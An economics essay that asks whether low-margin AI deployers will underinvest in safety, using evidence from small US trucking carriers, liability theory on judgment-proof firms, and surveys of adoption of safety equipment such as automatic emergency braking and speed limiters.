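# Will Low-Margin AI Deployers Underinvest in Safety? Evidence from Trucking

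## Deployers, trucking companies and the meaning of underinvestment

A deployer is a firm that puts an AI system into use or offers it to customers. Many deployers did not build the model in their product. They buy access from a model supplier, a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and sells its use or releases it, and they add an interface, some instructions and a way of finding customers. Deployers decide on many of the safety features around the model, meaning equipment, software or procedures whose main purpose is to make harm less likely or less severe. A small deployer that competes on price has an obvious reason to spend less on these features. Because the AI market is young, it is hard to tell from that market alone whether such firms will buy enough safety when no law requires it. American trucking is a much older market of small firms that compete on price, and truckers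 have a long record of buying safety equipment, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a regulator required it.

Two invented firms show how AI deployers resemble trucking companies. The first is a three-person company that sells dental practices a chatbot to answer patients' questions after hours. It pays a model supplier for every reply and charges each practice a monthly fee. It could make the chatbot safer, for example by testing longer before each update or using a second model to screen replies about medication. Either would raise its costs, and a rival that skips them can charge less. The second firm is a carrier, a company that moves freight by truck. It owns four trucks, bids for loads against many other carriers, and can buy its trucks with or without equipment that makes a crash less likely. Both firms can harm people who aren't their customers, such as a patient who gets bad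 advice about a painkiller or a family in the car ahead of the truck.

### A trade of very small firms

There is no agreed count of American carriers. *Trucking By the Numbers* (Wolfe, 2026) cites federal data showing more than 1.2 million active motor carriers and nearly 3.5 million registered combination trucks (a tractor with its trailer). In a companion article, Wolfe writes that over 500,000 carriers compete for about 2.2 million drivers. The two carrier counts are presumably based on different definitions of a carrier.

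The typical trucking company is tiny by any count. *ATA Releases Latest Edition of American Trucking Trends* (2025), from the American Trucking Associations, the industry's largest trade body, reports that 91.5% of carriers run ten or fewer trucks and 99.3% run fewer than 100. About 52.9% have a single truck, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025 Overview* (2025), and many of these are owner-operators, drivers who own the truck they drive. These percentages are rough, since FleetOwner's overview a year earlier put single-truck fleets at 66.2%. They are also shares of companies, not trucks, so a carrier with 10,000 trucks counts the same as a carrier with one, although PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, describes pricing power as concentrated among a relatively small set of national carriers.

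Trucking is easy to enter. Lockridge (2026) recounts that new carriers flooded in when spot rates (the price of a single load, agreed at short notice) spiked during the Covid pandemic, and by the end of 2023 nearly 70% of carriers had one or two trucks. PitchBook notes that small operators with high fixed costs and thin margins leave quickly in a downturn.

Spear (2026), the president of American Trucking Associations, told a Senate subcommittee about "chameleon carriers", firms that collect safety violations, drop their corporate identity and register again with no trace of the old one. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) launched a new registration system in May 2026 that should make these firms easier to detect. Spear represents established carriers, which lose business to chameleon carriers, and he did not say how many chameleon carriers there are.

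The American Trucking Associations blames fragmentation for intense competition and low profit margins. The usual measure is the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. The American Transportation Research Institute, the industry's not-for-profit research organisation, found that 2025 margins averaged below 1.0% among truckload carriers, which fill a trailer with one customer's freight, and among refrigerated carriers (ATRI, 2026). Flatbed carriers lost 0.5% on average, while tank carriers made 4.0%. Margins were healthy only among less-than-truckload carriers, which combine several customers' shipments in one trailer, and among fleets of more than 1,000 trucks.

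ATRI put the average cost of running a truck at $2.336 a mile, and its full study, *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), found that trucks averaged 85,991 miles in 2025. That comes to about $201,000 a year per truck, so a carrier with a 1% margin keeps roughly $2,000 a year from each truck.

These numbers come from a bad year, the third of a freight recession, and conditions have since improved. Truckload carriers had done even worse in 2024, when their average margin was negative, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession*. Spot rates reached roughly $3.65 a mile in the second quarter of 2026. Overdrive's *Trucking's 2025 operating costs hit all-time high* cites an analysis showing that rates, adjusted for fuel and higher costs, had passed the level that produced the profits of the Covid boom. In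 October, Lockridge (2026) reported in *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* that demand was still sluggish, but that rising costs and tougher enforcement had taken enough trucks off the market to change the outlook.

ATRI's survey also underrepresents small fleets. More than 90% of carriers in the industry have ten trucks or fewer, but Lockridge reports that only 22.4% of the fleets that answered the survey had 25 or fewer. Truckload carriers were underrepresented too. The averages are therefore decent evidence about mid-sized and large fleets but weak evidence about owner-operators.

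### What counts as underinvestment

A firm underinvests in safety when it spends less than would be worth its cost once harm to everyone counts. The law-and-economics literature has an exact version, which Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, sets out. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The efficient level of care is the *x* that makes the total

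*x + p(x)h*

as small as possible. At that point the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Spending below it is underinvestment, and spending above it is waste. Some accidents still happen at the efficient level. And a firm that spends less than its larger rival does not underinvest merely for that reason, because the rival may face different risks or may be overspending.

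The test is simpler for a single piece of equipment. A hypothetical device costs $1,000 a year and cuts a truck's yearly chance of a $5 million crash from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That reduces expected harm to society by $2,500 a year (0.0005 times $5 million), which is more than the device costs, so a carrier that leaves it off underinvests. Real devices are harder to assess, but crash records at least allow an estimate of these quantities for trucks. For the dental chatbot, both the chance of a harmful answer and the size of the harm would be guesses, so underinvestment is harder to prove there even if it is common.

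### Why a carrier might leave the device off

The most basic reason is that the harm falls on outsiders, since most of the $5 million is injury and death in other people's vehicles. If carriers never had to pay for that harm, the device would be worth only what it saved them in wrecked trucks, lost working days and injured drivers. Liability law moves the cost back to the carrier. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm chooses the efficient level of care on its own if it must pay for all the harm it causes and is able to. A carrier that can pay $5 million therefore gains the full $2,500 from the device and buys it.

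Most small firms cannot pay $5 million. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets and insurance fall short of the harm it may cause. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so in Shavell's illustration an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability like one that brings $30,000. If the carrier has $100,000 of its own assets and $700,000 of liability insurance (the law requires carriers to hold some), it and its insurer can lose at most $800,000 between them. The device lowers their expected loss by 0.0005 times $800,000, or $400. If the insurer prices the device perfectly, the carrier gets $350 of this as a lower premium and $50 as less risk to its own assets. The carrier would pay $1,000 to gain $400, so it does not buy the device. The other $2,100 of benefit would have gone to crash victims, whose losses above $800,000 would otherwise go uncompensated.

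A carrier can underinvest even if its owner does the sums correctly and its insurer gives every discount the device earns, because $4.2 million of the loss from the accident would fall on people outside the carrier and its insurer.

The carrier's incentive also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability a carrier pays for any harm it causes, but under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes due care eliminates its liability rather than just making it less likely. If courts treated the device as part of due care, buying it would remove the carrier's whole expected liability, which without the device is one thousandth of what the carrier can lose.

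| Most the carrier and its insurer can lose | Yearly worth of the device under strict liability | Yearly worth of the device under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $400: does not buy | $800: does not buy |
| $1.5 million | $750: does not buy | $1,500: buys |
| $5 million | $2,500: buys | $5,000: buys |

The carrier buys the device once it has at least $2 million at stake under strict liability, or $1 million under negligence, even if it couldn't cover the full cost of the crash. But the negligence column applies only if a court knows about the device and expects carriers to have it. That is a strong assumption for a new product, and a stronger one for a new kind of software check.

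More insurance would help if the insurer can see what the firm does. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 and no insurance, who gains $100 by cutting the risk of a large accident by 0.1 percentage points. With $500,000 of cover at a premium that tracks the risk, the same cut is worth $500. A carrier with $5 million of such cover would save $2,500 in premiums and would buy the device. But firms with few assets have little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, since much of the premium would pay for losses they would otherwise leave to the victims. Requiring full cover by law can also backfire if the insurer cannot observe care. In Shavell's 1986 analysis, the insured firm then takes no care, because care no longer saves it anything.

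An insurer can cheaply check whether a truck has a device installed, and Shavell expects premiums to reflect such equipment more readily than behaviour such as staff training. The care three people take in testing a chatbot before an update seems much more like training than like equipment.

Trucking's legal bills show some sign of the asset cap. Fleets of more than 1,000 trucks spent 3.6 cents a mile on litigation in 2025, which ATRI attributes to plaintiffs demanding more from large fleets because those fleets have more to lose. This fits the theory, but it only shows who faces large claims, not who buys what equipment. The theory also implies that firms that cannot pay for the harm they do will enter a risky business too readily, as well as take too little care once in it. Requiring every entrant to fit a safety device does not address the surplus of entrants.

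Customers might give carriers the incentive that liability does not, by paying more for safety, but they would first need to know which carriers are safer. A shipper (the firm whose goods need moving) can compare prices and delivery times in minutes, but it learns almost nothing about the device from experience, because a truck has no such crash in 99.9% of years without the device and in 99.95% of years with it. A dental practice that has used a chatbot for six months without a complaint has likewise learned little about the chatbot's safety. Even a shipper that knew exactly how safe each carrier was would have limited reason to pay for safety. It would benefit from undamaged freight and from staying out of court, but the remaining benefit would go to other people on the road.

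Reputation could still discipline a firm whose bad record eventually came out, if the firm had something to lose by it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model a seller who promises high quality that buyers cannot check before purchase. A seller who keeps the promise earns a profit every year. One who skimps makes a larger profit once, after which every buyer learns of it and none returns. At an interest rate *r*, keeping the promise is more profitable as long as the one-off profit from cheating is less than (1 + *r*)/*r* times the honest yearly profit, or 21 times at 5%. In a perfectly competitive market, however, the price just covers the cost of honest production, so the honest yearly profit is zero and any gain from skimping makes cheating more profitable. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot verify,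 and the better product disappears from sale. To keep sellers honest, the price has to stay above the competitive level, or sellers have to invest money that they cannot recover when customers leave.

Trucking fits the pessimistic case closely. A carrier's main asset is its truck, which it can sell to another carrier if it fails. A chatbot company that rents its model has even less to lose by closing. Klein and Leffler also assume, in a footnote, that a disgraced firm cannot start again in the same industry under a new name, but chameleon carriers do. The fit has limits, though. The profit that matters in the model is what the firm earns above what its owner's time and equipment could earn elsewhere, and operating margin is only a rough proxy for that. Large carriers with long contracts and a recognised name also have something to protect.

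A carrier may also want a device and be unable to pay for it. Suppose the device instead costs $4,000 up front and saves its owner $2,000 a year in minor collisions for five years. Any carrier with cash or a willing lender should buy it. A carrier that makes $2,000 a year per truck and cannot borrow has to save for two years or go without. Until it has the device, both the carrier and other road users are worse off. The buying habits of small fleets are at least consistent with this. Among specialised carriers, which include flatbed and tank fleets, those with fewer than 26 trucks spent under 13 cents a mile on trucks in 2025, against 33.2 cents for those with 26 to 100. ATRI notes that small fleets generally rely on cheaper used equipment. But used trucks were cheap that year, so a carrier that could afford a new truck might still have chosen a used one. Spear blames a 12% federal tax, which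 adds around $24,000 to the price of a new truck, for putting off investment in safer equipment. His association is campaigning to repeal the tax.

These causes of underinvestment need different remedies. A loan helps a carrier that lacks cash, but it doesn't give a carrier reason to buy a $1,000 device that would gain it only $400. Published safety ratings could inform shippers, but shippers would still not be the people at risk. Direct safety regulation affects judgment-proof firms immediately, as Shavell observes, but it works only as well as the regulator can design the rule.

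### Why a thin margin proves little by itself

A 1% margin does not mean that a firm cannot afford safety, because the margin does not affect whether the device saves more than it costs. Suppose the original $1,000 device also prevented $700 a year of small repairs. The carrier with $800,000 at stake would then gain $1,100 from the device, so it should buy it whether its margin is 20%, 1% or below zero. If anything, a carrier that is losing money needs the extra $100 most. Without the repair savings, a carrier with $800,000 at stake would lose $600 by buying the device, whatever its margin.

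Trucking companies spend heavily on safety while earning little. Spear testified that the industry's own survey put the total at $14 billion a year in 2022. That is about 1.5% of the $906 billion in revenue that American Trucking Associations reported for 2024, a larger share than the average truckload carrier kept as operating profit in 2025. An industry-wide total doesn't show whether the spending was enough, which carriers did it, or how much of it the law required.

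Low margins matter indirectly. A firm that earns little builds up few assets, so it stays judgment-proof for longer. It also has less cash, and lenders have less reason to trust it. Its owner has less room to act on conscience, because giving up $600 a year for a device that protects strangers is a much larger sacrifice out of $2,000 than out of $20,000. Competition can also cause both thin margins and skimping on safety, without either causing the other. Finding that low-margin carriers have less safety equipment would therefore not be enough to show which of these mechanisms is responsible.

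The effect of one such route is easy to estimate. Suppose the $800,000 excludes the value of the business itself, and the crash would close the carrier permanently. A profit of $2,000 a year, continuing indefinitely, is worth about $40,000 today at 5% interest, so halving a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing it is worth $20 a year. At a 10% margin, the same truck would earn about $22,000 a year, and the same reduction in risk would be worth about $220. Adding that to the $400 still leaves the carrier about $380 short of the price of the device.

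## Do small and unprofitable carriers buy less safety equipment?

Small trucking companies are less likely to have expensive safety equipment than larger ones. The clearest figures come from a survey of fleet managers by two trade magazines, *Heavy Duty Trucking* and *Work Truck*. Lockridge (2024), in *What Safety Strategies and Technologies are Trucking Fleets Using in 2024?*, reports that 9% of fleets with under 25 trucks used automatic emergency braking (AEB), compared with 48% of fleets with 25 to 99 trucks and 43% of those with 100 or more. AEB senses an imminent forward crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. No rule required it on heavy trucks, so the fleets that used it had either chosen it or bought trucks that came with it.

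The gap between large and small fleets depends on the equipment. Speed limiters, which cap a truck's top speed, were the most common device, used by 51% of all fleets, but they were more than twice as common in fleets above 100 trucks as in those under 25. The gap was smaller for forward-facing cameras, which were used by 40% of fleets above 100 trucks and 30% of those below. (These two numbers are approximate at best. About two thirds of respondents had fewer than 100 trucks, so the figure for all fleets should be about 33%, but Lockridge gives 39%.) Among all fleets, 48% used air disc brakes, 38% lane departure warning, 35% forward collision warning and 30% automatic emergency braking.

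The contrast between cameras and AEB is roughly what the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. A camera can show that the truck driver wasn't at fault, which benefits the carrier, while much of the benefit of AEB goes to the people in the car ahead. Speed limiters fit the theory less well, because they save their owner fuel. Perhaps small fleets have less use for them, because someone who owns and drives a single truck can choose to drive slower, while the owner of 200 trucks needs a way to control 200 drivers.

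Carriers can also improve safety in ways other than buying equipment. Respondents' most common safety strategy was keeping vehicles well maintained, and 59% mentioned strict hiring standards. Lockridge doesn't break these answers down by fleet size, so small carriers might make up for some of the missing equipment in other ways.

### How large is the gap?

The magazines emailed people in their own databases, and only half of those who answered ran for-hire fleets. Another 32% ran private fleets, which carry their own company's goods, and 15% ran government fleets. Neither kind has to compete for freight on price. Lockridge does not give the number of respondents. If there were 200, the 9% would represent six or seven fleets, and chance could explain the difference between 48% and 43% but not the difference between 9% and 48%. Overall use of AEB fell from 38% in the 2022 survey to 30% in 2024,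 probably because the mix of respondents changed.

The survey also counts fleets instead of trucks, which tends to make large fleets look better equipped. Suppose every truck had the same 10% chance of having AEB, and a fleet counted as a user if any of its trucks had it. Then 10% of single-truck carriers would be users, against 65% of ten-truck carriers and nearly all carriers with 50 trucks. This can't explain the whole gap, because it would also put the largest fleets well ahead of the middle group, and they aren't. But the share of trucks with AEB probably differs less between small and large carriers than the survey's 9% against 48%.

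Owner-operators with one truck avoid this problem. The research foundation of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association surveyed more than 700 of them a few years earlier and found that 21% had AEB, 24% had forward collision warning and 57% had road-facing cameras, according to Transport Topics' *Industry, Regulators Target Higher Adoption Rates for Onboard Safety Technologies*. *Accelerating the Adoption of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (Staples, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a parallel survey of 200 trucking executives, mostly from larger fleets, in which 23% had AEB on at least three quarters of their tractors. Others had it on some of their tractors, so the large fleets were still ahead, but by much less than in the magazines' survey.

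Even among big companies, larger carriers seem to adopt more safety technology. Corsi, Cantor and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Underlying the Adoption of New Safety Technologies*, sent questionnaires to 1,025 of the largest for-hire carriers in 2005 and received 415 replies. They asked about 26 technologies, from mobile phones to rollover prevention, and concluded that large firms operating over long distances led adoption. The survey is weak evidence about small carriers because it covered only the largest companies, chosen as the most likely to have the money, and its summary gives no adoption rates by size.

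All of these surveys probably overstate how much equipment carriers have. Dan Murray of ATRI says in Transport Topics' *How Fleets Evaluate Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that carriers that don't invest in safety technology also don't answer surveys or phone calls. If small carriers are especially unlikely to respond, the true gap between small and large carriers is wider than the published one.

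A real gap still wouldn't prove that small carriers underinvest. A device is worth more on a truck that drives further, and the long-distance firms in the 2005 survey had more exposure to the crashes that these devices prevent. Suppose the $1,000 device in the earlier example prevents $2,500 a year of expected harm on a truck that drives 86,000 miles a year, about the average in ATRI's cost survey. If harm rises in proportion to mileage, the device isn't worth its price on a truck that drives less than about 34,000 miles a year, so a local carrier that leaves it off such a truck isn't underinvesting, even when harm to other people is counted.

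### What small carriers say stops them

The most detailed study of small carriers' reasons for not buying safety equipment is *Onboard Safety Systems/Trucking Industry Demographics* (2016), but its data are old. Murray, Pickett and Flanigan collected them in 2008 and 2009 for the federal regulator FMCSA. They surveyed 44 carriers, 25 of which had fewer than 50 trucks, about lane departure warning, collision warning and stability control. About nine in ten had no experience with any of these systems. When asked what would put them off buying, the carriers named the purchase price 39 times. The next most common answer, that a system might be hard to use, came up seven times.

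Collision warning systems cost $1,000 to $3,000 per truck at the time, and lane departure warning systems cost $800 to $2,000, with lower prices for larger orders. An earlier analysis for FMCSA had estimated that a collision warning system would pay for itself in 24 months. A carrier that believed this estimate should have bought the system, even if it had to borrow the money. But Murray and colleagues note that the analysis did not apply well to small carriers, whose finances and insurance differ from those of large ones.

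Many small carriers had reason to doubt that they would see a return on safety equipment. Some carriers had tried a few units and had not seen the drop in crashes that suppliers promised. Others did not think they had a safety problem. An industry adviser to the study suggested that small fleets may never have had a rollover and may trust their own driving more than a device. Andrew King of the owner-operators' foundation told Transport Topics that the technologies "don't necessarily resonate" with people who have driven for more than 20 years without causing an accident.

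But a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. At the crash risk in the earlier example, a truck's chance of going 20 years without the crash is 98% without the device and 99% with it. A carrier with 5,000 trucks would expect five such crashes a year without the device and two or three with it, so it could learn from its own records within a few years.

Insurance makes the problem worse. When the 44 carriers listed what would encourage them to buy, their most common answer was lower insurance costs, but Murray and colleagues found that commercial insurers gave no discount for installing a device. A carrier's premium would fall only later, if it had fewer crashes. A single truck rarely crashes anyway, so the insurer would see little improvement to reward. In the earlier example, $350 of the carrier's $400 yearly gain came from a lower premium, so without the discount the device is worth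 only $50 a year to it.

Insurers' practice may have changed since, and it varies by device. King attributes much of the popularity of road-facing cameras to insurance discounts. A manager at Daimler, a truck maker that sells driver-assistance systems, says in Transport Topics that insurers now offer lower premiums to fleets with those systems. But Murray says more recently that trucking insurers generally give no discount up front.

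Trying new safety equipment also costs small carriers more. Murray and colleagues interviewed 112 people at a large truck show, most of them owner-operators or from fleets with fewer than 50 trucks. Nearly 85% said they would accept at most one day off the road to repair a safety device. A carrier with one truck earns nothing while it is being repaired. Large carriers can test a few units from competing suppliers while the rest of the fleet keeps working.

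It is less clear that small carriers lacked the cash. Murray and colleagues also studied 20 carriers in depth. Two of the three small ones had money available before they began looking into a system, while most of the larger ones did not. Three carriers are too few to generalise from, especially as the researchers chose two of them because they already used the equipment.

### Waiting for prices to fall, or for used trucks

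Waiting to buy may be a sensible decision for some small carriers. Murray says in Transport Topics that large fleets get the bugs fixed and buy enough units to bring the price down, so small fleets that can go without the equipment for three to five years then get a better product for less.

Suppose a device costs $2,500 today and will cost $2,200 next year, and the carrier borrows at 10%. Waiting a year saves the carrier $300 on the price and $250 in interest. If the device would save the carrier and its insurer $400 a year, all of which would go to the carrier, the carrier gains $150 by waiting. But if the device would prevent $2,500 of expected harm a year in total, other people bear the remaining $2,100 during the delay. Waiting can therefore be underinvestment even when it is rational for the carrier.

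Large fleets wait less because they gain more from having the device now. Not everyone should wait, because the price won't fall unless someone buys early. Ideally, the trucks that would benefit most would get the device first, but their owners are not always the ones with the most to lose in court.

Small fleets tend to buy used trucks, which come with whatever equipment the first owner chose. Several truck makers now fit AEB as standard, so buyers get it unless they ask for it to be removed. A manager at the leasing arm of Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, says in the same article that about 90% of buyers keep the company's standard package. A small carrier that buys one of these trucks second-hand will get AEB several years after the first owner did, whether or not it wanted the system.

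The 9% figure may therefore partly measure the age of small fleets' trucks. Lockridge doesn't separate new trucks from used ones, and an adviser to Murray and colleagues complained that their survey hadn't asked about the difference either. If used trucks are the main explanation, the gap should shrink on its own as equipped trucks reach the second-hand market. It should persist if small carriers avoid equipped trucks or don't keep the systems working.

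### Can education raise adoption?

If small carriers go without equipment because they don't know about it or underestimate its return, information should help. FMCSA tried this with Tech-Celerate Now, a programme it started in 2019 to persuade carriers to buy driver-assistance systems. The programme produced guides, videos and an online return-on-investment calculator, and promoted them at trade events and on trucking radio. According to Truck Parts and Service, it gave no money directly to carriers.

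Staples and colleagues surveyed drivers and trucking executives in 2020, before the main campaign, and again in late 2021. The share of drivers, many of them owner-operators, who were at least mostly familiar with the technologies rose from 52% to 60%, while the share of executives stayed at about 80%. The share of drivers who reported AEB on at least three quarters of their fleet's tractors rose from 14% to 22%, and the share of executives who did rose from 23% to 28%.

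The campaign probably caused little of this increase. Different people answered each survey, there was no comparison group, and truck makers were changing what they offered. In the second survey, people who had heard of the programme were asked whether it had helped persuade them to buy something. Of these, 13% of the 69 executives and 4% of the 204 drivers said yes, or about 17 of the 791 people who completed the survey. The full effect could be larger, because a carrier that replaces its trucks every several years might not have needed to buy anything in so short a time.

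Most of the executives knew the technologies well, but only a minority had them on most of their trucks, which suggests that ignorance wasn't their main obstacle. Over 40% of the drivers thought that AEB made driving less safe, and carriers worry about losing drivers who dislike the equipment. An owner-operator who dislikes it can choose not to buy it, so part of the size gap may have nothing to do with money.

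The calculator lets a carrier enter its own figures for 11 technologies and estimates the return over five years. It includes liability for crashes but leaves out insurance premiums, which may take years to adjust, and litigation costs, which vary too much between carriers. Even with perfect estimates, the carrier in the earlier example would have no financial reason to buy the device, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

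FMCSA has continued the programme. Officials from the American Trucking Associations' technology council said at a March 2026 press conference that adoption was rising and that updated calculators were helping fleets evaluate the equipment (Transport Topics, 2026).

### Are unprofitable carriers less safe?

Fleet size is a poor stand-in for profit. Large carriers differ from small ones in mileage, management, truck age and how much they can lose in court, so the surveys above can't isolate the effect of a thin margin. A better test compares each carrier's finances with its safety.

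Britto, Corsi and Grimm (2010), in *The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance*, matched the annual reports of 657 carriers from all the major segments of the industry with federal safety records. They found evidence of a link between a stronger financial position and safety performance. If richer carriers are safer, it may be because they can afford to spend more on safety. But crashes also cost money, so a bad safety record can weaken a carrier's finances, and a competent manager may improve both safety and finances.

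A safety record also doesn't show what equipment a carrier bought. Soro, Haworth and colleagues (2023), in *An examination of the relationship between financial performance and safety factors*, point to evidence that financial pressure can lead firms to cut safety investment and can also affect how they pay their drivers. A struggling carrier whose pay encourages drivers to hurry could have more crashes than other carriers with the same trucks.

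Recessions offer a rough test, because they squeeze margins across the industry at once. Murray and colleagues report that purchases of safety systems fell sharply in 2008 and 2009. During the recent freight recession, Murray told Transport Topics that adoption had levelled off or fallen over two years. Both reports fit the idea that carriers cut safety spending when money is tight. But carriers also replace fewer trucks in a recession, and much of this equipment comes with a new truck. They may have been putting off buying trucks rather than cutting safety spending in particular.

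The best recent data on differences between carriers doesn't include their finances. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) tracked 1,365 for-hire carriers with at least 100 trucks from 2009 to 2022. After adjusting for cargo, region, mileage and other differences, it found that larger carriers had lower rates of violations and crashes. A carrier twice the size of another had 14% fewer unsafe-driving violations per truck. If that holds at every size in the sample, a carrier with 1,600 trucks would have about 45% fewer of these violations per truck than one with 100.

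Carriers that relied entirely on leased owner-operators had 32% more violations of working-hours rules per inspection than those that used only employees, and 27% more maintenance violations. But they had about 5% fewer injury crashes per truck. The researchers had no clear explanation, though they suggest that owner-operators may be more experienced. Since carriers with more violations can have slightly fewer crashes, violations are an unreliable measure of the harm that small operators do.

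The same data gives some reason to consider management before money as an explanation. For five of the six safety measures, over 70% of the variation came from stable differences between carriers, and the rest came from changes within carriers over time. The safer carriers mostly stayed safer through 14 years that included a deep recession and the Covid boom. If a carrier's safety depended mainly on that year's profit, it should have changed more from year to year. But a carrier that is consistently less profitable than its rivals could be consistently less safe for that reason.

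People who sell or study safety equipment often attribute its adoption to culture. A marketing director at Bendix, which makes braking systems, says in Transport Topics that adoption depends more on a fleet's safety culture than on its size. Murray and colleagues likewise found that most adopters of every size had a strong safety culture, and that they often kept buying without solid data to justify it. It is hard to know how much culture explains, since buying safety equipment is one of the things that makes a carrier's culture look strong. The National Academies' sample also starts at 100 trucks, so the stability it shows is weak evidence about a carrier with four trucks and no credit, for which one bad year could decide whether it buys a new truck at all.

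## Speed limiters and cameras, which can pay for themselves

A speed limiter costs a carrier almost nothing, because it is a setting in the engine computer that nearly every modern truck already has. A sensor counts the turns of the gearbox's output shaft, and the computer calculates the truck's speed from that count, the axle ratio and the tyre size. Once the truck reaches the chosen speed, the computer withholds the extra fuel needed to go faster. Most heavy trucks built since 1999 have such a computer, according to *Speed Limiting Devices* (2016), a rule proposed by FMCSA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates how vehicles are built.

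The owner protects the speed limiter's setting with a password. The tools for changing it cost $500 to $1,000, according to *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012). Large fleets often get these tools with their trucks, while someone who buys a single truck usually has to pay a dealer to change the setting.

A limiter controls only the engine, so a vehicle can still exceed the set speed going downhill. In 2008 a coach with a 72 mph limiter crashed on a downhill road in Utah, probably at 88 mph, and nine passengers died. A limiter set at 65 mph also doesn't stop a truck from going 60 in a 45 mph zone. In a survey for the Transportation Research Board's *Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (2008), 88% of respondents thought drivers were probably speeding on slower roads to make up time.

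### What five miles an hour is worth

Many fleets voluntarily limit their trucks' speed, both to improve safety and to save fuel. In the same survey, 90% of respondents named safety as a main consideration in choosing the top speed, and 69% named fuel mileage. Most respondents called limiters successful at improving fuel economy (76%) and reducing crashes (56%), and 44% called them successful at reducing tyre wear. Only 103 of about 1,500 recipients replied, so these percentages are rough.

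A technical council of the American Trucking Associations (ATA) told the regulators that each extra mile per hour reduces a truck's fuel economy by 0.1 miles per gallon. By that estimate, a truck that gets 6.5 miles per gallon at 70 mph would get 7.0 at 65. Over the 85,991 miles that ATRI gives as the 2025 average, slowing down would save 945 gallons a year. NHTSA and FMCSA valued diesel at about $3.24 a gallon in 2013 dollars, so the truck would save about $3,060. A truck that got 7.5 miles per gallon at 70 mph would save about $2,320.

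Driving slower also saves a little on tyres. The council said that each mile per hour above 55 takes 1% off the life of the tread. ATRI puts tyre costs at 5 cents a mile, or $4,300 a year for this truck, so driving 5 mph slower saves roughly $215. That brings the total saving to about $3,275 a year, more than the $2,000 that a carrier with a 1% margin earns from a truck.

Few trucks would save this much, because the calculation assumes that the truck drives every mile at its top speed. A truck that drove half its miles at that speed would save half as much. NHTSA and FMCSA estimated that a 65 mph limit would save 377 million gallons a year across all combination trucks. That is only about 108 gallons for each of the nearly 3.5 million registered today, presumably because many trucks already drive at 65 or rarely use fast roads.

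At the lower speed, the truck in the example needs another 94.5 hours to cover the same distance, so the carrier saves about $35 for each extra hour on the road. Every carrier that Hanowski and colleagues studied paid its drivers by the mile. Such a carrier keeps the $35, and the driver gets no extra pay for the extra hour. The carrier may still lose money if its drivers quit or if it needed the truck elsewhere, but a large fleet with spare trucks can often absorb the delay.

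An owner-operator who slows down saves fuel but loses time. Slowing down pays if the owner-operator has spare hours and values them at less than $35 each. If federal limits on working hours leave no spare time, the truck covers about 6,140 fewer miles a year. If the owner-operator keeps $1 a mile after paying for fuel, tyres and repairs, slowing down loses about $6,140 of income and saves about $3,040 on the remaining miles, a net loss of about $3,100. With no spare time, the limiter pays only if the owner-operator keeps less than about 50 cents a mile.

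Some evidence suggests that speed limiters save money for the average truck. A Canadian government assessment, which Hanowski and colleagues review, found that running at 65 mph instead of 70 cut overall costs by 2%, even after counting lost productivity. The busiest operators could still lose money. NHTSA and FMCSA noted that a small carrier driving at 75 mph can sometimes deliver a day sooner than a rival whose trucks have speed limiters, and so win the job. They estimated that a 65 mph rule would cost owner-operators about $50 million a year, less than 1% of their labour income, though they had little data.

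For an owner-operator, who can simply drive at 65, the limiter adds nothing except the inability to hurry when a load is late.

### Do limited trucks crash less?

A truck has 16% more kinetic energy at 70 mph than at 65 mph, so slower trucks almost certainly have less severe crashes. It is less certain that they have fewer crashes.

Hanowski and colleagues compared 14 carriers that used speed limiters on their trucks with six that didn't, using the carriers' own crash records from 2007 to 2009. The records covered 15,866 crashes and about 138,000 truck-years (a truck-year is one truck for one year). Reviewers who didn't know which carriers used limiters picked out the crashes that a limiter might have affected. They included only crashes on highways with a speed limit of at least 60 mph, and excluded those with causes such as ice, brake failure or a sleeping driver.

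| Crashes per 100 trucks a year | Limited trucks | Unlimited trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant crashes, all trucks pooled | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Relevant crashes, average of carriers' yearly rates | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes, all trucks pooled | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| All crashes, average of carriers' yearly rates | 11.2 | 9.1 |

The researchers preferred the averages to the pooled rates because pooling gives the largest carriers the most weight. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between carriers, the rate of relevant crashes was 1.94 times as high without limiters (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.49). The difference in average rates for all crashes was not statistically significant.

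The study's biggest problem is that the carriers could not supply mileage. Eleven of the 14 limited carriers were less-than-truckload, and eight averaged under 500 miles per trip. All six unlimited carriers averaged 500 miles or more. If the unlimited carriers' trucks drove twice as far on highways each year as the limited carriers' trucks, they would have had about twice as many highway crashes even if limiters did nothing.

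Hanowski and colleagues argue that a better safety culture can't explain the result, because a better culture should have reduced other crashes too, and the overall rates were similar. This is a reasonable reply about culture, but it doesn't address mileage. Trucks that mostly drive on highways should have more highway crashes and fewer scrapes in loading yards, which would produce much the same pattern. The overall rates are also unreliable, since some carriers recorded every scraped mirror and others recorded only serious crashes.

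Schneider, a large carrier that has limited its trucks to 65 mph since 1996, told the regulators that trucks without limiters accounted for 17% of its miles but 40% of its serious collisions. Their serious collision rate per mile was therefore more than three times that of its limited trucks. But the comparison doesn't adjust for drivers and routes, which may have differed, and Schneider was petitioning for a mandate.

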